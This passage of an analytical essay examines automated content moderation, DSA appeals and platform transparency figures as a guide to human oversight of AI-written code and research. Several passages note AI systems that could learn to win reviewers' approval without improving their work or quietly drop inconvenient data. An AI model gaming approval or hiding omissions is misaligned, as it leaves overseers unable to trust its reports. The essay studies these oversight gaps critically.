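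Until now, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU have also had little chance to argue their case when they appeal. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that users couldn't explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the Commission made these promises legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

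Even a successful complaint can come too late. Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. In October 2026, Meta disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a US movement against President Trump, on the day of its nationwide protests. According to *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026), the account was unavailable for hours, and its administrators waited even longer to get back in. Meta apologised and said its AI system had mistaken unusually high activity for a bot. The organisers rejected this explanation and accused Meta of censorship. Whichever explanation is right, restoring access couldn't give the movement back the hours it lost on the day it most needed the account.

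Appeals are even less effective at revealing harmful posts that stay up. The person who posted a scam or a threat won't complain that the platform left it up. Someone else has to see the post, recognise the problem and report it. If a group shares hateful posts only among people who agree with them, perhaps nobody will report the posts.

Defenders of the appeals system can reply that users report what software misses. Disputes about posts that platforms left up accounted for 39% of the Appeals Centre's eligible cases, and the Centre sided with the user more often in these than in disputes about removals. However, three civil society organisations submitted about half of the left-up posts that the Centre reviewed. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, submitted hate speech that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed, and the Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the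 cases it could review. User reports therefore work well where an organisation has time to look for harmful posts, but many languages and subjects may have no such organisation.

Platforms can also make reporting easier. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram has taken 11 to 20 clicks, and many users gave up, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026). Meta has promised to put the reporting tool within two clicks. This should bring in more reports, but only about posts that someone has already recognised as a problem.

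### A person who only approves

A platform could technically comply with Article 20(6) without giving complaints much human attention, because the article requires supervision by qualified staff but doesn't clearly require a person to read each complaint. Software might recommend rejecting an appeal, and a reviewer with hundreds more waiting might click "agree", which would add little to the original decision. Mitchell and colleagues describe this approval fatigue among people who oversee AI agents.

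It is unclear how often this happens. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta apparently automates complaint handling as well as moderation. The group Repro Uncensored told her it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Its founder, Martha Dimitratou, said account holders described their efforts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence users attach and what part automation will play. EFF argues that human moderators should decide appeals promptly. It also reports that, according to researchers in the Arabic-speaking world, ways of getting mistakes fixed there have "all but collapsed".

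The 30% reversal rate is some evidence against the worry, since a system that always confirmed the first decision would reverse nothing. But it doesn't prove that people examined the cases, because a stronger model could reverse 30% of a weaker model's decisions while a person approved each result without reading it.

Platforms could make human review more than a formality, for instance by having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the software's answer, so that they couldn't just agree with it. This would cost more, but the number of appeals is small enough to make it practical. Whether people really decide appeals is therefore largely up to platforms and regulators.

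### Whether rule-writers still learn from cases

Willner knew that "sexually explicit" was a bad phrase because he saw how moderators applied it. He also said that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to avoid violence, and that at launch it refused to give facts about sharks. A policy writer who sees few real cases might never think to check for this kind of mistake.

Willner's method helps to some extent, because it requires writers to compare the model's decisions with their own. But the writers choose the test posts, so they may leave out new slang or unfamiliar kinds of jokes. Cases from outside also pass through software before they reach the writers. If a classifier wrongly treats a type of post as harmless, reviewers may never see the posts that would reveal the problem.

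One remedy is the Oversight Board, which selects disputed cases from Meta's platforms and examines the rules behind them in much more depth than an ordinary reviewer could. In a case it decided in 2024, a Pakistani politician had told parliament during a political crisis that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged a news video of the speech 45 times. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether the video broke the rule against inciting violence. Meta's experts left it up, and the Board agreed with them. Policy writers can learn from a case like this that a rule needs to deal with figurative political speech, which they would not learn from a statistic about average accuracy.

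The Board can examine only a small selection of cases, but other bodies can reveal patterns across many. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed cases in which platforms had left up posts reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. For TikTok, the figure was 83%. Because of how users choose cases, these figures aren't error rates, but a policy writer can use them to decide where to look.

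Companies, however, don't have to act on what they learn, because the Appeals Centre's decisions aren't binding. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the cases brought by the three civil society groups, but by its May 2026 report it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Platforms had rejected the rest or not replied. After a Champions League match in March, the Centre reviewed 20 racist posts on Instagram. Many of the disputed posts compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online.

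A serious weakness in the argument from rules and appeals is that it can treat "people" as a single group. Meta's policy writers may have more control than they had when thousands of moderators interpreted their rules, but that doesn't mean users have more control over Meta. Regulators can make a company change its procedures, but only slowly. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, and if Meta takes the full four months, users will have waited almost three years for a text box.

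### Who would appeal against AI work

People could keep control of AI-written code or research in a similar way, by writing the instructions and standards that AI systems follow. It is harder to say who would appeal, as users do in moderation. Someone whose post disappears usually notices, cares about the outcome and knows what they meant by the post. EU law also entitles them to an explanation and an answer. Few people affected by faulty AI work have all these advantages.

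The person who asked for the work is the most obvious one to complain about mistakes in it. A developer will complain if a new feature crashes, and a manager may notice that a report has left out a competitor. But people often give work to an AI system because they lack the time or skill to do it themselves, which makes them less able to spot subtle mistakes. Someone who can't read code can tell that a shop's checkout page doesn't load, but not that it stores passwords insecurely.

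Customers can notice some faults that the developer missed. If an online shop misapplies a 10% discount code to a $50 order, a customer charged $48 instead of $45 may ask for the $3 back, but one charged $42 will probably say nothing. Complaints would reveal the overcharging but not the undercharging, much as appeals reveal wrongful removals better than harmful posts left up. Unlike a moderator, though, a developer may find a fault without a complaint, because a program that crashes leaves an error log and the shop's accounts may show the missing money.

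Some companies pay outside security researchers for reporting weaknesses, which gives them a reason to examine code they don't use. Unlike an appeal, this can uncover a fault before it harms anyone. But outsiders usually can't see most of a company's internal tools, and an attacker may find a weakness first and keep quiet about it.

In research, replicators repeat a study or reanalyse its data to see whether they get the same result. They could find that an AI system had dropped inconvenient data from an analysis without reporting it. However, replication takes time, often earns little credit and requires access to the data and methods. If AI systems produce papers much faster than people can repeat the studies, most results will go unchecked unless someone builds on them and finds a problem.

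The law offers little help so far. In August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, but only as a search engine, the law professor Steve Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Article 20 covers platforms' decisions about what users post, and gives no right of appeal to someone whose business loses money because of a chatbot's faulty code.

Nobody would know to complain about mistakes in some AI work. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to enter a new market, and the system wrongly reports that demand is too low, so the company stays out. Customers never learn what they might have bought, and managers see no loss that would make them reopen the question. The company could pay an outside analyst to challenge some of these reports, but that would be an audit rather than an appeal.

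## The view that posts are too unlike code and research

An outside analyst might need days to challenge that market report properly, whereas a moderator can usually read a post and apply a rule in seconds or minutes. People who think moderation tells us little about AI work can point to this difference. Their argument, which again has to be reconstructed, runs as follows:

1. Judging a post is a small, well-defined task, which is why platforms could hand it to software.
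2. Judging a large code change or a research result may take hours, rare expertise, or knowledge of effects that have not yet appeared.
3. Organisations therefore can't automate the judging of AI work in the same way, or would have different reasons for doing so.

If this is right, moderation and AI work have what Bartha calls a critical difference, and the analogy fails. But premise 1 is only partly true of posts, and premise 2 is true of only some AI work.

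### How the two tasks differ

Moderators work very fast. Tania Chatterjee, who interviewed social media moderators in India, found that they routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each (University of Queensland, 2025). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) described a TikTok moderator in Colombia who had a target of 900 videos a day and about 15 seconds for each. Comparable timings for large AI-written code changes are hard to find, but if an engineer needs four hours to review one properly, a moderator working at the Indian rate would review 750 posts in that time.

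The tasks also differ in other ways:

| | A typical post | A large code change | A research result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | Seconds | Hours | Hours to months |
| Expertise | The language and the platform's rules | Programming and knowledge of this particular system | Often a specialist in the field |
| Context | Often none beyond the post, sometimes local slang or politics | How the rest of the program uses the changed code | Earlier studies, the data and how the researchers handled it |
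| Delay before errors show | Often days, if a user complains | Minutes to years | Often years |
| Harm per error | Usually small, occasionally grave | Anything from a misplaced button to a leak of customer data | Wasted work, or bad decisions based on the result |
| Is there a right answer? | Often, but people dispute many of the cases that matter | For some properties, such as whether a sum is correct | For a proof, yes; for what to study next, rarely |

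There are many exceptions. Someone can die if a moderator misjudges a post that contains a real threat, and many code changes only fix a spelling mistake.

Moderation is also quick partly because platforms designed it to be. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small language model for labelling content, explains that platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. Policy teams try to write black-and-white rules so that different reviewers reach the same decision and software can learn to predict it. Specialists can consider a case more broadly, but they are too slow to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions.

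A review time of 15 seconds therefore shows how long a company allows for a decision, and a good decision might take much longer. If a software company gave its engineers a checklist and 30 seconds per change, code review would look easy too, but the engineers would probably miss most of the serious faults.

### Posts that people can't agree on

The Pakistani parliament speech, which Meta's software flagged 45 times, shows how much a reviewer may need to know to judge a hard post. The politician spoke a few days after former prime minister Imran Khan was arrested. He described what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and applied it to Pakistan's officials. A reviewer had to understand Urdu, see that the sacrifice was a metaphor, and know that Pakistani politicians often use such language. It also mattered that the speaker named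 no specific targets and that a news outlet had posted the video to inform people. Meta made an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat, but it was then only in Meta's internal guidelines, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024).

The two reviewers who disagreed were the only ordinary reviewers who looked at any of the 45 reports. The video then received further review because the outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts an extra check. If an ordinary user had posted the same video, Meta might well have removed it after the second reviewer's decision. The Board also consulted experts on the language and culture before it ruled. This process is closer to academic peer review than to a 15-second decision.

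The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) describes a video that 67 users reported between January 2022 and July 2023. Software and human reviewers found no violation, but Meta's policy team later disagreed and removed the video. Meta took 18 months to reach a final decision, by which time the video had 21.8 million views. The Board overturned the removal, although a minority of its members thought Meta was right because the video showed the victims' names and faces.

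Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, at least by the Oversight Board's standards. In a case about news reporting on the Taliban, two reviewers found that a post broke the rules. The Board disagreed and took their shared mistake as a sign that Meta's rules were unclear.

The Board mostly sees unusually difficult cases, and these can't show how common disagreement is. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) said they knew of only two studies that had measured disagreement directly among moderators. Both asked moderators to judge old comments from large discussion forums on Reddit. Pairs of moderators disagreed about 23% of the comments in the first study and 13% in the second. The moderators' judgements also differed from what had actually happened to the comments, in 28% of cases in the first study and 26% in the second.

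Other studies report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two people each remove half of all posts, they would agree on half the posts by chance, so agreeing on 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. Their kappa was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they went by their own opinions, so the written rules helped, but the annotators still disagreed often. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers reached only 0.27, though they were judging posts on which two AI models had already disagreed.

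*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers far more decisions, with 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. But many of these "moderators" were simple bots. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a banned topic.

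In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, while 8% began and ended with a person. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputed actions came from cases involving only people. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how often people disagreed with each other.

The bots' mistakes support the view that most posts are easy to judge, since the "entrenched" removal is obviously wrong. Alipour and colleagues found that the right outcome was usually clearer from the text when people had reversed a bot than when a human decision had gone undisputed. Disputes between people were much harder to predict. The best of six language models scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions but about 0.51 on these disputes, where guessing would score about 0.5. Today's strongest models might do better, but they would still have to predict a decision on which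 moderators had disagreed.

Most posts are harmless and need no careful judgement. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that only 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful. But the posts that do need careful judgement can be hard to pick out. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about posts that divide people, such as satire, coded language and slurs that a group has reclaimed. If a platform's human reviewers get only the posts its software is unsure about, they may never see these cases.

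Posts are therefore quick to judge, but some are very hard to judge correctly. This weakens the claim that moderation was suitable for automation because it was easy. Platforms automated it even though people often disagreed about the right answer in hard cases, so the lack of a clear answer may not prevent the automation of research review either.

Posts are still faster to review than code. If a platform doubts a moderation decision, it can ask three moderators to vote, which takes about a minute of their time. Asking three engineers to review a large code change might take 12 hours.

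### A proof that a program could check

Some AI work is easier to judge than its size suggests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. But it is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

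The next day, Lean's users announced that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Software could do nearly all the work for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the statements, and several independent programs checked the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran an independent program on nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and that it found no errors.

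Having several checkers was useful because a checker can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had the kind of bug that can let a false proof through. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

People had to judge whether the statement meant what it should. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Xena, a blog about Lean, shows how such a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but nobody could prove it. A statement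 that is accidentally too weak would be more dangerous, because an AI system could prove it and the proof would pass every check.

Checking the statement can be slow. Xena's examples include a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. An AI-written classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

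People may also assume that a program has checked more than it has. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might think so.

AI can leave people with only a single line to write. Anthropic reported that when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the only mathematics people wrote was the statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them.

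A correct proof can still be impossible to follow. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein is writing a guide, but its 265-page draft relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

People who only want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true have excellent oversight of this piece of AI work, even though probably nobody has read all of it. The forecast that people will stop examining AI work is correct here, but the warning that they will lose the ability to notice errors is wrong. Understanding why the hypothesis is true would still take a lot of work.

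### Work that no program can check

Mathematics is unusual because a short statement can describe exactly what people want, which is rarely possible for software. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 for which Rein chose programming tasks because a machine could check them. The AI-written code often passed its unit tests but was still unfit for use.

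A test can confirm that a login page rejects a wrong password, but not that the system behind it will stay secure for ten years, because that depends on future changes to the code and on attacks that nobody has invented yet. If nobody has broken in after a year, the system may be secure, or attackers may not have tried very hard.

Research directions are just as hard to check. Some enthusiasts want to use AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think this could greatly expand discovery if done well, but would probably cause lasting damage if done badly. Lean can check every theorem in the resulting library, but not whether it was worth building or whether mathematicians will find it usable. People will have to judge that, and they may not know for years.

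Relins and Birks give a more general reason to think that such work resists oversight. They write about policing, where officers have long used narrow tools, such as software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. An officer doesn't need to repeat the software's calculation, because researchers have measured how often it is wrong and the officer adds knowledge of the case that the software lacks.

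Relins and Birks argue that this division of labour fails when an AI system summarises evidence or writes an assessment, because the system is then doing the officer's own analysis. To find a mistake, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. A police force therefore can't fully have both a proper check and the time savings. They conclude that human oversight of such work, as organisations now conceive it, is incoherent. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it for specific policing tasks.

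This is probably the best argument for separating posts from AI work, since a moderation classifier is a narrow tool whose errors a company can count. But Relins and Birks offer no experiment on how well reviewers do, and they go too far in treating checking work as the same as repeating it. Mathematicians confirmed Alpöge's proof without being able to produce it themselves. Even without a program like Lean, a reader can check a quotation or add up a column of figures much faster than they could write the report. The argument is more convincing about what an AI system leaves out. If a summary of a witness statement omits a threat, the officer will probably find out only by reading the statement.

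Relins and Birks's distinction also fits moderation poorly. They count any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose AI, however narrow its task, so Meta's new language-model moderators would belong with AI analysts rather than older classifiers. Yet Meta can still compare a model's decisions with those of its experts and count the differences.

For oversight, the task seems to matter more than the type of model. An AI system that sorts customer complaints into ten categories is doing work much like moderation, even if the same model also writes research papers. The objection that posts are too unlike AI work is therefore weak for sorting complaints and much stronger for a research programme.

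### Opposite conclusions from the same difference

Where AI work is harder to judge than posts, people could draw either of two conclusions. One is that moderation is a poor guide to such work. Platforms had millions of past decisions with which to train and test their software, and each decision was a choice among a few options. A laboratory deciding whether to stop reviewing AI-written research has nothing comparable, and it may keep its reviewers because it can't tell whether the AI is good enough.

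The differences could also support the opposite conclusion, that human review is in more danger in code and research than it was in moderation. If companies gave it up where it took 15 seconds of a low-paid contractor's time, they seem even less likely to keep paying experts for hours of it. But this assumes that only the cost of review matters, and an organisation also has reason to consider how much a mistake would harm it and how often the machine makes one.

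Suppose a moderator earns $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assume, and takes 20 seconds per post. Each review then costs about 11 cents. Suppose also that the software is wrong about 5% of posts, that the moderator catches 80% of its mistakes, and that each uncaught mistake costs the platform $1. Review would save an average of 4 cents per post, so the platform would lose money by paying for it.

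Suppose an engineer takes four hours to review a code change, at $100 an hour. The review costs $400, which is 3,600 times as much as reviewing the post. If 5% of changes contain a serious fault, the engineer catches half of them, and each missed fault costs the company $50,000, then review prevents an average loss of $1,250 per change, and the company should keep paying for it. If the AI improves so that only 1% of its changes have a serious fault, that figure falls to $250, which is less than the review costs, and the company would do better to stop.

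So organisations can keep expensive human review while dropping cheaper review elsewhere. The argument from easy cases to hard ones works best when a mistake does the organisation little harm, or when the machine rarely makes one.

Evidence from Twitter also suggests that cost alone doesn't decide how much a platform reviews. Tonneau and colleagues had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and looked for them again five months later. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online. They estimate that Twitter could have cut users' exposure to hate in English by 80%, for about 1.3% of its annual revenue, by having people review the tweets that software ranked as most likely to be hateful. They conclude that the persistence of hate speech "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits".

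Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove scams than ordinary tweets and 17 points more likely to remove adult content, but barely more likely to remove hate. It may have cared more about scams and adult content, or its software may have found them more easily. Either way, Twitter did not use human review to remove more of the hate, even though it could afford to and the hate seriously harmed users.

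High stakes might better protect human review where the company itself bears the loss, but only if people recognise the stakes in advance. Relins and Birks describe an AI summary of an incident report, which looks like a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection. They add that many small uses of AI can together change what a police force knows and how it makes decisions, even if none seems important enough to review.

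Reliability is harder to assess. Some people expect AI systems to match what users want so well that they will need little human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers often train these systems on people's approval, which is a poor guide to quality if those people aren't paying close attention. A system could then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. They would accept such training as part of oversight only if someone also checked the approvals against independent evidence.

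For posts, a company can get evidence about whether review is still needed fairly cheaply, by asking experts to judge a few thousand decisions. For a research direction or the long-run security of a system, it may have to wait years. So nobody can tell whether review is still needed for much of the work that is most expensive to review. A cautious organisation would then keep its reviewers, but one in a hurry might treat the absence of visible failures as proof that it no longer needs them.

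## What a falling human share of moderation measures

The forecast that people will examine less and less AI work and the proposal to treat the human share as a gauge of oversight both rest largely on percentages that platforms publish. These percentages are easy to misread. In November 2025, after putting more than 400 London safety jobs at risk, TikTok told its critics that over 99% of the rule-breaking content it removed was taken down before anybody reported it, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). This means that users rarely reported the content first, not that 99% of moderation was automated. TikTok's own moderators find some of the content, and the figure doesn't show who decided to remove it.

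### What the percentages count

Moderation involves finding posts that may break a rule and then deciding what to do with them, and software can do either job without the other. A classifier may flag a video that a moderator then removes, or software may delete a spam link that a user reported. Statements of reasons have separate fields for detection and decision, but company announcements often mention only one. Zuckerberg's 99% figure for terrorist content, for example, was about detection.

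The automated share of decisions also depends on which decisions a platform counts. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) explains that software screens every upload before it appears, removes clear violations and sends doubtful cases to moderators, who remove the video or let it through. Moderators also check user reports, appeals and videos that are becoming popular.

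Most published rates cover only removals, so they leave out every video that a moderator watched and allowed. Suppose software removes 80 videos and sends another 100 to moderators, who remove 20 of them. Software makes 80% of the removals, but people make 100 of the 180 decisions about suspicious videos, or 56%.

Far more posts never reach a person. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide, roughly 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. Software removed 153 million of the videos, which leaves about 23 million that people presumably helped to remove, or one upload in 1,500. Even if moderators watched and allowed nine videos for each one they removed, they would have seen less than 1% of uploads.

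On the largest platforms, people probably always reviewed only a tiny fraction of everything posted. What fell was their share of decisions about posts that software or users had already flagged. This matters for the forecast because a software team whose engineers read every change starts from a human share of 100%, and moderation at this scale offers no example of people giving up a habit of reading everything.

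### Why TikTok's figures are not one series

TikTok's figures seem to show software steadily taking over:

| Period | Automated share | What TikTok counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80% | Videos that broke its rules |
| 2025 | Up to 85% | Content removed under its Community Guidelines |
| October to December 2025 | 87% | Videos removed worldwide |
| July to December 2025 | 93.8% | Rule-breaking content of many kinds in the EU |

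The 80% comes from TikTok's October 2024 statement on its third DSA report, which put the previous year's figure at 62%. The statement mentioned only videos, but that month a spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the 80% applied to all rule-breaking "content". The 85% comes from Jacobs's report for the British radio station LBC. The 87% follows from the worldwide removals above.

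The highest figure is from TikTok's sixth DSA report, published in February 2026. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that it removed about 112 million items in the half-year. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* says that total covers videos, livestreams, adverts, product listings and, for the first time in these reports, comments.

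TikTok's statement on its fifth DSA report listed 27.8 million removals under the Community Guidelines for the first half of 2025. The number quadrupled in six months, and adding comments to the count could explain much of the increase. Comments are short, very numerous and often plain spam, so software may remove nearly all the bad ones by itself.

This change in what TikTok counts could raise the automated share even if TikTok changed nothing about how it handles videos. Suppose 28 million of the 112 million items were of the kinds it had counted before, and software still removed 85% of those but 97% of the other 84 million. The automated share would then be 94%.

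TikTok had also changed what it counted in earlier reports. Its second DSA report, for late 2023, covered a broader range of automated actions than the first, which may also explain some of the rise from 62% to 80%. The report for late 2024 added TikTok Shop, according to TikTok's statement on its fourth DSA report. The EU then made all platforms use a common template, starting with the second half of 2025. Until then, companies had used different formats, labels and categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

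The fairest comparison is between the figures for videos, which rose from 80% in 2024 to 87% in late 2025, though even these may cover different regions. They suggest that automation increased, but by about half as much as the jump from 80% to 93.8% implies.

### What the EU database adds

Every platform has to fill in the same fields in the public database of statements of reasons, which should make platforms easier to compare. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms, covering late September 2023 to late January 2024, and found that platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically. But TikTok alone submitted 54% of the statements, so the overall result mostly reflects TikTok's decisions.

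The most recent large study, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), compares all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, which is close to the 93.8% in its report. But the two sources don't cover the same actions. TikTok's report lists 259 million actions that it took against breaches of its terms without an outside notice, while the database has 169 million statements about such actions.

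Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated, although Meta's transparency reports describe extensive automation, including the automation of four in five Facebook removals in early 2025.

Pinterest's figures are similarly inconsistent, with 99% of its statements marked as involving manual detection and a partly automated decision, but very high levels of full automation reported elsewhere. The ambiguity of the word "partly" may explain some of this. If a moderator judges one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it, one company might report 10,000 fully automated decisions, while another might report 10,000 partly automated ones because a person judged the original. Trujillo and colleagues ask the EU to define these terms more clearly.

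X marked nearly all its statements as manual, yet reported acting on nearly all the posts on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X sends the database only decisions about illegal content, about 220,000 in that half-year, whereas its own report lists almost 21 million actions for breaches of its terms. The problem is not new. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) found that X had reported no delay in any of its 628,000 statements from March to October 2024, and Papaevangelou and Votta had already called X's data unreliable.

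The three studies can also be put side by side to see how many statements each platform submitted in an average month:

| Platform | Sept 2023 to Jan 2024 | March to Oct 2024 | July to Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 59 million | 81 million | 28 million |
| Facebook | 24 million | 33 million | 31 million |
| Instagram | 3 million | 38 million | 9 million |
| Pinterest | 18 million | 10 million | 28 million |

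Instagram's monthly total rose about thirteenfold and then fell by three-quarters. Waves of spam could have caused some of this, but with swings this large, platforms probably also changed what they submit. A percentage calculated from such totals could change a lot even if moderators' work stayed the same.

Trujillo and colleagues caution that a mismatch in their comparison shows that two accounts of the same work differ, but not which one is right. The cause could be an error, a different reading of the law or a different way of counting. If a platform left some actions out of both accounts, the data would not show it.

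### Inferring automation from speed

Bluesky, a smaller social network, publishes every label that its moderation service attaches to a post, such as "porn" or "rude", along with the time. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of the labelling is automated without relying on the company's description. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) measured the delay between each post and its label for about 10.7 million labels from 2025. They assumed that software applied the labels that came in large numbers within seconds, and that people were probably involved in those that took hours or days.

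The labels fell into two clear groups by median delay, which was 5.5 seconds for "porn" but 8.4 days for "rude" and 10.8 days for "threat". Bluesky's transparency report mostly supports this reading. According to the report, people apply the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance, but only 18% of nudity labels and 8% of self-harm labels.

A label for sexual art at first seemed to contradict the method because it typically took 10.8 days, yet Bluesky reported that people applied none of these labels in 2025. Singh and colleagues found a likely explanation in the previous year's report, which said that moderators mostly used the label when users appealed after software had mistaken art for pornography.

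Delay is still an imperfect sign of human involvement. Half of Bluesky's takedown labels arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post. Singh and colleagues count these among the labels with more human involvement, but a program that runs on a schedule could also produce such a narrow range. Software that rescans old posts also produces long delays. At Pinterest, the median post was 372 days old when the platform acted on it, which by this method would suggest a great deal of human work.

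The human share of moderation was about 6% if people applied all of Bluesky's slower labels, or about 4% if software did the takedowns. Despite this small share, people handled most of the labels for insults, threats and intolerance, which require more judgement than pornography usually does. They also depended on someone bringing posts to them. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues found 17 that seemed to deserve one of the slower labels, and none of the 17 had received one.

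### Two ways to reach 5%

Suppose a platform makes 100 million moderation decisions in a year, and people make 20 million of them. If the total grows to 400 million a few years later and people still make 20 million, the human share falls from 20% to 5%, even though people do as much work as before. If the total instead stays at 100 million and the platform gives 15 million of the human decisions to software, the human share also falls to 5%, but people lose three-quarters of their work.

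| | All decisions | Human decisions | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 million | 20 million | 20% |
| Software takes on new decisions | 400 million | 20 million | 5% |
| Software replaces people | 100 million | 5 million | 5% |

Bluesky's figures show how easily the share can fall in the first way. If the number of posts labelled as porn doubled and nothing else changed, including the moderators' work, the human share would drop from 5.8% to 3.4%.

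This kind of fall can still do harm. If the 300 million extra decisions come from a fourfold increase in difficult posts, people are missing many cases that they would once have judged. If the decisions concern spam that platforms used to ignore, people have lost nothing and users have gained. But only replacement takes away review that people were already doing, so cases of replacement are the most direct evidence from the history of moderation for the forecast that human review will shrink.

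TikTok seems to have moved from the first pattern to the second. Social Media Today reported that 6,354 people were moderating its EU content at the end of June 2024, after increases of 162 and then 67 in successive reports. Software's share of video removals was rising at about the same time, so the human share fell even as the number of moderators grew slightly. That number had fallen to 5,807 by December 2024, according to *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* (Mobile Marketing Reads). Social Media Today reported that by mid-2025 the workforce was 26% smaller than in September 2023, although removals had increased.

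In its California report, TikTok states that moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over the course of 2024 because software took on more of them. This looks like replacement, which many moderators may welcome for this type of content. Staff numbers are less direct evidence of replacement, since some of the work may have gone to contractors whom TikTok doesn't count.

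Meta's 2026 changes look more like replacement than anything at TikTok does, because the *Financial Times* figure of about half concerned requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers. For the other platforms, the published headcounts are too inconsistent to show either pattern. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube reported 1,974 moderators for the first half of 2023. For the second half of 2025, it reported 6,024 whose work didn't depend on language, without explaining the number. It may have hired thousands of people or started counting a different group.

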